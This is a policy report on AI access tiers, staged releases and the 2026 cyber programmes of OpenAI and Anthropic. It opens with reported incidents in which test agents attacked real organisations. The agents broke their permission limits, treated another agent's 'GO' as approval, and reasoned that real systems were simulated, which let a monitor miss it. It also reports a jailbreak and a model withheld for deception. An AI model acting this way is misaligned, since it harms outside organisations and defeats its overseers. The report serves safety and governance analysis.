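| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, then entered the systems of a security company |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped on concluding that the company was real |
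| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information |

In *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, Muncaster (2026) reports that in the January incident, Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept it running. After failing to reach the target by permitted means, the model explored its surroundings and found the outside machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

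### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup for its three incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' written reasoning often described the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the models believed it.

By August 31, Anthropic was also blaming the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

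The later explanation has better evidence behind it. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the text to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown individual results from the incident were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, but it had little commercial reason to switch from blaming a faulty connection to blaming its own product.

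### Would limits on the agents have worked?

Checking users' identities would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the people running the tests worked for the developers or their partners and would have passed. Prosecution is also poorly suited to these incidents, because the main American computer-crime statute generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody meant to attack these organisations.

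Better isolation probably would have prevented the four Anthropic incidents. Anthropic agrees, and the models didn't need to break out of anything. Clear instructions about which systems were off limits might also have helped.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder case for advocates of permission limits, because the agents already had very little access and got more by breaking the software that enforced the limits. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. That is true only if the agent cannot get the credential another way, and a more capable agent has more ways to get it. OpenAI's agents found some credentials exposed online and stole others from servers. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, quotes a security executive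 who wants a true air gap, with no connection to other networks. An air gap may suit a hacking test, but an agent that books flights needs a connection.

Approval also has to come from outside the group of agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused after noting in its reasoning that nobody had authorised harm to real systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Software that accepted approval only from an identified person would have kept the first agent waiting.

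Monitoring might have stopped the attack. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. Staff also have to act on what they see. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was.

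Monitors can also fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

The model itself affects safety even when the permissions stay the same. In Anthropic's simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The gap between the models supports that view, though a simulation may not predict real behaviour well.

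OpenAI now bases how closely it supervises an agent on both the model's capability and its access to tools. The company requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This capability threshold does not determine who may use the agent.

### Deployers who drop the limits

Limits on what an agent may do protect a deployer who wants them. A criminal who runs an agent can grant it every permission, remove the spending limit, turn off the logs and approve each step of the attack. A company that hosts the complete agent can refuse to allow this, but a criminal can avoid the company by writing a scaffold or downloading a model's weights.

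Chan and colleagues look for other organisations that could intervene. A cloud provider could notice a large deployment and ask for proof of monitoring, but it would not see a small model running on a laptop. Banks and websites could require identifiers from agents, but an agent might imitate a human visitor, and a hacker who enters through a software flaw would bypass the check. Strict requirements would also give the few companies whose agents qualified a lot of power over everyone else.

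The last protection is the victims' own defences, which had mixed results in 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and the public registry automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. But when Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had entered, the first two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

The approaches therefore reach different risks:

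| Risk | Limits on who gets the model | Limits on what the agent may do | Punishing harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent oversteps while working for an honest user | Little effect, since the user passes the checks | Strong effect, unless the agent can break the limits | Little effect, since nobody intended the harm |
| A fraudster hides instructions that redirect someone else's agent | Little effect | Caps the loss | Works if police can find the fraudster |
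| A criminal uses a hosted model or agent | The host can refuse or cut off the criminal | Works for limits that the host enforces | Works if police can find the criminal |
| A criminal runs downloaded weights | Works only if the developer withholds the weights | Only limits set by outside services remain | Works if police can find the criminal |

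## Which access tiers and staged releases have been proposed?

Limiting an agent's permissions does little to stop a criminal who runs the agent himself, so someone still has to decide who can have the model. The first well-known attempt to restrict access this way involved a model that would now be considered small.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might misuse it, including writing fake news articles, impersonating others and automating spam. The company therefore published a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped few would do so at first, leaving time to discuss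 how to publish such models.

OpenAI worked out the rest of the plan as it went. In May it adopted staged release and began sharing the larger versions with research partners. The stages differed only in model size, which rose from 124 million parameters in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

The pauses between releases produced evidence. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's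 text, though it had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be usable.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the GPT-2 model it was withholding, and other developers released larger language models before November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field a complete test case. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, perhaps because the delay prevented it or because GPT-2 was never much use to propagandists. EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

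OpenAI alone chose the stages, the dates and the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

### Alternatives to publishing the weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should not publish the weights of some future models, at least at first. They called a model highly capable if it performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They did not claim that any 2023 model was already too dangerous. A model too risky to publish at first might become safe later, as society's defences improve.

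Seger and colleagues propose a staged release in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, offers successively larger versions of the model through an API, and watches how people use them. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, by contrast, let people download each version. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, it should probably not publish the weights, because users could remove those safeguards.

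This test can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because people who plan serious misuse may avoid a service that records their requests and wait until they can download the model. Seger and colleagues therefore also want testers to fine-tune the model before any open release, as outsiders would afterward.

Some researchers need more than an ordinary API. A gated download gives vetted recipients the model's weights, ideally with a unique fingerprint in each copy. A research API lets trusted researchers fine-tune and study a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer would check and record applicants' proposed use, past activities and funding. Seger and colleagues expect that companies flooded with requests may favour researchers who support their commercial interests. They therefore suggest that a body with members from several sectors handle access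 for researchers.

They also distinguish between using a system and benefiting from it. A drug-discovery system that could design poisons might stay in a few controlled laboratories while everyone gets the medicines. This works less well for a personal agent, which mainly benefits the person using it.

### Defenders first

In cybersecurity, the same skills help both attackers and defenders. If a developer withholds from everyone a model that finds software flaws, attackers may get a similar one elsewhere while defenders go without. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) return to their 2025 proposal for "differential access", which means arranging access to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers.

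Under the 2025 scheme, developers widely promote models with modest cyber skills, manage access to stronger ones, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders. The choice depends largely on the model's highest score in any area of cyber skill, on a scale from no ability to the ability of a well-resourced state.

An applicant's tier would depend on how securely it can use the model and how many others rely on the applicant. In one example, makers of operating systems get a model with minimal safeguards. Vetted security researchers can use a model to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. The developer would usually decide who gets which tier, but could leave the vetting to an independent body, particularly if the applicant is a competitor. Applicants might have to prove their legal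 status, describe their security practices, accept background checks on staff and name a specific task. Access could end when the task is done.

These criteria favour organisations that already have good security. A small hospital might not meet them, although it needs the help more than a software giant does. Giving the model to the hospital's software suppliers helps somewhat, because their fixes reach the hospital too. Ee and Kraprayoon now think access alone isn't enough for such organisations. They want governments to fund tools suited to hospitals and utilities, and to pay for engineers to install them.

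Governments may also know better than developers which defenders to help first. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that developers choose participants without seeing the classified intelligence on current threats. IAPS employs Kraprayoon, so this is not an independent endorsement.

### Tiers for biological tools

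Developers of biological AI tools often publish everything by default, without assessing the risk, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools, were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

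In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose four risk levels. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the framework. What a user must show depends on the risk level and on whether the user downloads the tool or uses it through an API.

| Risk level | Example | To download the full model | To use an API |
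|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2, low | Covers many kinds of protein or DNA sequence, without laboratory validation | Identity and legitimacy | Nothing |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identity, legitimacy and a reason for access | Identity and legitimacy |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identity, legitimacy and a specific project | Identity, legitimacy and a reason for access |

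Above level 1, an API user has to show only what someone downloading the tool would have to show one level lower. The host keeps control of the tool, so it needs to know less about each user. An API can also widen access, because people don't need powerful computers or much technical skill to use the tool.

For level 2, the developer might check an email address and an institutional affiliation. Level 3 adds evidence of a link to the scientific community, and level 4 adds a check of the project plan. Companies that make DNA to order are stricter with customers who want dangerous sequences, and often require signed approval from a biosafety officer. These companies ship physical material, while the AI tool supplies only a design. Carter and Butchello accept that tools connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight.

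The developer chooses the level, preferably with help from biosecurity experts. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developer trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Parameter count is not a factor. The method is still rough, and a month after publishing the framework, NTI had not yet clearly defined a set of risk tiers.

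*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, says access tiers need more work because checking identity does not reveal intent and a verified scientist can share a password. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a remedy based on the rules against money laundering. The host would verify each user, screen the sequences the tool generates, and watch for activity that doesn't fit the user's declared research. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) would instead put the tiers on the training data, so that fewer developers could build a dangerous tool.

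### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

The proposals for cybersecurity and biology each cover one field. Toh and Jain want a single scheme for everything from a small teaching model to a frontier agent. They hold that access should become narrower and more conditional as capability, autonomy and potential harm increase, and they sort systems into three tiers:

- Tier 1, AI for Learning: the developer deliberately limits what the system can do, and anyone may use it anonymously or download the weights
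- Tier 2, AI for Exploration: researchers and businesses get stronger systems, and may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring as capability rises
- Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI: vetted organisations with a legitimate need get hosted or similarly controlled access, with full records and no public weights

Toh and Jain propose keeping Tier 3 weights private because tests of a published model reveal little about how altered copies behave. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. They also set a capability ceiling above Tier 3 and argue that nobody should build or deploy a system that exceeds it.

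Four axes determine a system's tier: capability, consequence, usage and safety. The capability axis uses training compute to set a rough minimum, then considers benchmarks and, above all, tests for dangerous abilities. The consequence axis raises the tier of systems for fields such as biological design, defence and finance. On the usage axis, the developer's declared purpose sets a minimum tier. On the safety axis, a lack of safety evidence can move a system up one tier until the developer supplies it.

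The autonomy axis is the scale from 0 to 4 that Toh and Jain use. For an email assistant, the levels might look like this:

- Level 0: it drafts a reply when asked
- Level 1: it looks up an address after the user confirms
- Level 2: it plans how to clear the inbox and stops for approval along the way
- Level 3: it sorts the mail for weeks, with authority to move and delete messages
- Level 4: it starts further agents or obtains more computing power for itself

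Each axis indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the system takes the highest:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

C stands for capability, A for autonomy, D for the consequences in the system's domain and S for usage and safety. Using the maximum score prevents low scores from offsetting a high one. A biological design tool that scored 2, 1, 3 and 1 would average 1.75, which rounds to Tier 2, but its highest score puts it in Tier 3.

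Toh and Jain do not work through any systems, but their criteria give roughly these results:

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Consequence | Usage and safety | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chat model, offline, for learners | 1 | 1 (level 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same model as an agent that sorts email | 1 | 3 (level 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier agent that runs long software projects | 3 | 3 (level 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

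The autonomy axis alone leaves the email agent's tier unclear. Toh and Jain say that autonomy levels 3 and 4 push a system toward Tier 3 even when its capability indicates only Tier 2, but they don't mention systems whose capability indicates Tier 1. The usage axis resolves this by putting any system offered for autonomous operation in at least Tier 3. Taken literally, the scheme would let only vetted organisations use an agent that files newsletters, on the same terms as a frontier agent.

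The restriction would also be nearly impossible to enforce. The email agent and the offline chat model use the same weights, which anyone may download under Tier 1 and connect to an inbox. A regulator could stop companies from selling email agents to the public but could hardly stop people from making their own.

A fraudster's message could trick an email agent into forwarding password-reset emails. Denying the agent permission to forward mail would reduce this risk more than vetting its owner would.

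### Combining capability and autonomy differently

Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies harm. If so, a very small harm stays fairly small even when a system is highly autonomous. But their rule lets autonomy alone put a system in the top tier. A rule that multiplied harm by autonomy would be closer to their reasoning.

Suppose the small model has a potential harm of 1, the frontier model has 100, and level 3 autonomy multiplies either number by 10. Suppose also that Tier 2 starts at 50 and Tier 3 at 500. All of these numbers are invented.

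| System | Score | Tier by multiplication | Tier by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chat model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small email agent | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Frontier chat model | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Frontier agent | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |

Multiplication distinguishes the frontier agent from both the email agent and a frontier model that only answers questions. But it requires measuring the amount of harm, which nobody can do well, whereas taking the maximum requires only a rough ranking on each axis. A single multiplier would also be wrong for some uses. Autonomy might multiply the harm from scams by far more than 10, because a swindler can run thousands of copies of a small model.

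A simpler change would keep the rankings but let high autonomy move a system up one tier only if its capability or domain already put it in Tier 2. The email agent would then stay in Tier 1, while a moderately skilled hacking agent would move from Tier 2 to Tier 3. A scam agent built on a small model would also stay in Tier 1. Placing it in Tier 3 would not close this gap, because a scammer could still download the model's weights.

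The formal part of the scheme does not settle which rule is best. Toh and Jain write B for the widest access a system may have, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download by anyone, and require that

∂B/∂C ≤ 0, ∂B/∂A ≤ 0, ∂B/∂D ≤ 0 and ∂B/∂S ≥ 0.

If a system's capability, autonomy or consequence increases and nothing else changes, permitted access must not widen. Stronger evidence of safety may widen it. At the capability ceiling, B is zero. The maximum, the multiplied score and the one-tier increase can all meet these conditions.

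The position that Toh and Jain oppose can also satisfy their inequalities. If anyone could download any system below the ceiling, access would already be as wide as possible, so it would never widen as capability rose. Toh and Jain call the inequalities their model's prediction, but these are requirements they impose on the rules, so no observation could prove them wrong.

### What the proposals leave open

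| Proposal | What decides the tier or stage | Who decides | What a user must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 release by OpenAI | Model size, with a review of the evidence between stages | The developer | Nothing, except for partners with early access |
| Seger and colleagues | An assessment of risks and benefits | The developer, under government oversight | For gated access: proposed use, past activities and funding |
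| Ee and Kraprayoon | The model's cyber skill, and the defender's security and importance | The developer or an independent vetting body | Legal status, security practices and intended use |
| Carter and Butchello | The tool's potential for misuse, and whether users can download it | The developer or a hosting platform | Anything from nothing to a specific project |
| Toh and Jain | The highest tier on any of four axes | Preferably an independent evaluation body | Nothing in Tier 1, often identity in Tier 2, legitimate need in Tier 3 |

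Only Toh and Jain make autonomy a separate axis, and they don't give numerical boundaries for any axis. They place Tier 2 below "frontier thresholds" and Tier 3 "at or near the frontier". The frontier also moves, so a system could drop from Tier 3 to Tier 2 without becoming any less dangerous, just because a competitor had released something stronger.

A rejected applicant may also have nowhere to complain. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises less concern about tiers themselves than about who sets them, on what published criteria and with what recourse. Toh and Jain describe no appeals procedure. Carter and Butchello want hosting platforms to apply transparent criteria consistently, which would at least give an applicant grounds for appeal.

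Enforcement across borders is harder still. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They want an international body to set the tiers, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets technical standards for the internet. But companies follow those standards voluntarily because their products couldn't communicate with other companies' products otherwise. A developer that ignores the access tiers has no such problem, and may gain the customers whom stricter developers turn away.

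There is also little evidence that the tiers would work. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a tier and ten of them are malicious. A check that catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of honest ones would stop nine of the ten but also turn away about 2,000 honest people. Missing one malicious applicant might be acceptable if the risk is fraud, but not if the tier gives access to a tool for designing pathogens. Toh and Jain don't estimate either error rate, and the GPT-2 release provides no data on them because OpenAI never vetted the people who downloaded it.

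## How have developers' staged releases worked in practice?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic ran programmes that vetted their users, mostly for cybersecurity work. OpenAI began by offering extra help to individuals who could prove their identity, while Anthropic gave its strongest model to a short list of organisations. By December the companies' programmes looked much more alike.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

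OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to repair them or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI therefore looked for information about the person making the request. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer blocks on security work, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only group with more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited all users from stealing data, making malware and attacking systems without permission.

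In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. It also added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model that refused fewer security requests and could examine a program for flaws without its source code. A smaller group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers got this model first. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers who wanted no record kept of their requests, because it could see little of how they used the model.

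OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differed by access tier. In one example, a user asks for working attack code for a published flaw in a popular website-building tool. A defender might need such code to check that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers to write a program that detects vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the attack code and provides a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks to test the attack on a live website, the model refuses the verified defender, but a user in the top tier, with GPT-5.5-Cyber, receives software that carries out the attack.

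The request named the website but gave no proof that its owner had agreed, so the answer depended on the user's tier. The higher tier gave users GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI blocks requests in two ways. It screens them with separate software, and it trains the model to refuse some of them. In August, it divided its access programme into two tiers that reflect these methods. Daybreak Blue removes the screening. Daybreak Red supplies a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks, such as finding zero-days. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced security requests, including ways to bypass a login and to chain several flaws into one attack.

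| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference on this test, because the model itself still refused requests. OpenAI recommends Blue for more routine work, such as investigating a break-in or reviewing code. Red made a very large difference. In one published example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and reads the cookies saved by Chrome. Security testers and thieves may both need such a tool, so most of the protection for requests like this has to come from checking and monitoring the user.

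OpenAI became more selective as its security models grew stronger. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, its first dedicated security model rated Critical. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that attackers could use it to make their attacks much more powerful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that even approved members of Daybreak Red had to wait, though OpenAI says it will extend access to all of them.

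### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with far fewer users. In April it believed that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under the programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and had no plans to release the model to the public.

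The list was short, but repairs by members such as Apple and Microsoft reach every customer who installs the update.

Organisations lobbied Anthropic for access over the next two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that each had to meet its security requirements, and that for most of them it estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

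### Arguments for broad and narrow vetting

OpenAI's main argument for broad vetting is that no company should decide who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, telling reporters that nobody "should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI wanted clear criteria and automated identity checks so that small organisations could qualify too. It also saw little point in waiting for a decisive capability threshold, since attackers were already experimenting with AI and could get more out of existing models with better scaffolds and more computation. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's action plan rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organisations.

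Anthropic argued that a model like Mythos Preview was too dangerous for a wider release because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. It expected many rivals to have similar models within six to 12 months and feared that some would release them without protection. Anthropic intended Glasswing to give the most important defenders a head start.

The disagreement was partly about different models. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of a model already on sale, whereas Mythos Preview was a large advance that Anthropic had not sold to anyone. OpenAI also began with a small group when it had a Critical security model of its own. In June, Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.2% of that number.

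### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted organisations. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes Mythos 5 as Fable without the strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, the model it had judged two months earlier to be too dangerous to release.

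If a member of the public and a vetted security company both ask for help exploiting a flaw, Fable's safeguards flag the public user's request and route it away from the model, while Mythos 5 answers the company's. The customer's tier determines only which safeguards apply, so neither model size nor a capability test run without safeguards can distinguish the two products.

This design lets the public use the model for nearly everything else, such as programming or analysing documents, but it makes safety depend on how well the safeguards work. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it still had to develop the "highly robust" safeguards a general release would need. It released Fable 5 a week later. It said Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, but they could still be too weak.

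Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within days, and Anthropic suspended the model for all customers on June 12 to comply with a US government order. Anthropic objected that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety replied that Anthropic itself considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so Fable could be dangerous too if its safeguards were easy to get around. Anthropic's objection also implies a weakness in its own staged release, because a public version with imperfect safeguards will sometimes give people what only vetted users should get.

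Fable's safeguards also covered language model development, and sent such requests to a less capable model. Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when this happened, but dropped that plan after complaints. Users would have found a hidden restriction hard to contest, because they would only have seen a worse answer.

### The tiers at the end of 2026

Anthropic replaced its short list with a broader system in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest. With the two Daybreak tiers and the public versions, the companies' arrangements for cybersecurity are now:

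| Tier | Who may have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public | Anyone | General models that refuse most advanced security requests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the separate screening |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | Security models; GPT-6 Cyber for a selected group first |
| Anthropic, public | Anyone | General models that block most security work, though not ordinary secure coding |
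| Anthropic, Defense Access | Verified individuals on paid plans, and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

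All three of Anthropic's tiers include recent Mythos models, but the safeguards differ by tier. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. Six months later, independent researchers with paid accounts could apply to use a newer Mythos model, and Anthropic now aims to decide these applications in two days. These researchers still cannot use the model for everything that Red Team members can.

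The checks get stricter with each tier. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual who wants Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe their security work. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access usually needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work. It must also state that it runs background checks and uses company-controlled devices. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government, and the applicant must explain which tasks the tier below does not allow.

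Some of these checks rely on the applicant's word. An in-house testing team must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not say that it contacts the system's owner every time. A dishonest team could pass by doing mostly legitimate work.

Anthropic also considers who might ultimately benefit from access. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including a risk that someone could compel it to share access. Anthropic is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

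Both companies try to prevent strangers from using an approved account. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic requires multi-factor login for Defense Access, and from December 15 the login method must also resist phishing. These measures make stolen passwords less useful, but they don't stop an approved user from deliberately helping someone else.

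Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and by default people review requests that its automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention and can still join. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI uses monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations.

People can also get access indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into security products. Anthropic approves each service separately. For example, a security firm can use Claude on a customer's systems, and the customer doesn't have to pass the checks because it receives only the finished work and never sends the model instructions.

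Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Selling an unapproved service to customers is one ground for removal. If an organisation using the Claude Console, Anthropic's interface for developers, exceeds its seat limit, it loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence. This is more recourse than Toh and Jain's proposal provides, although Anthropic also decides the new application.

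Neither company's published tiers depend on how autonomously the agent works. A Red Team member who approves every command needs the same kind of access as one who lets an agent run overnight. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex, its coding agent, to have software review risky actions before they run. It also advises them to isolate their agents and specify which systems the agents may access. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained that model to stay within the limits that researchers set. But the customer chooses most of the limits, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident broke through the limits set for them.

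### Releases that companies held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Vetting users would not have solved these problems. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

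Google released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that the model took first place on a general index of AI ability on October 28. A limited release is not in itself evidence that a company considers a model dangerous, because companies also use small groups to find faults in a new product or to save scarce computing power.

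Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In August, Anthropic had considered its safeguards good enough to make a pause unnecessary. With the new policy, the company effectively admits that it cannot simply reuse the Fable design for each stronger model, since the public version depends on those filters.

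Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The company describes this as an experiment. Unlike Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program, which restrict customers, this rule restricts the developer's own staff. During the wait, they can have access to the model but can't use it for this research.

### What defenders found and fixed

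The best public data on results come from the first weeks of Glasswing. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed.

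Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and use. The model estimated that it had found 23,019 flaws, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, but the counts at later stages were much smaller.

| Stage, for flaws the model rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
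| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |

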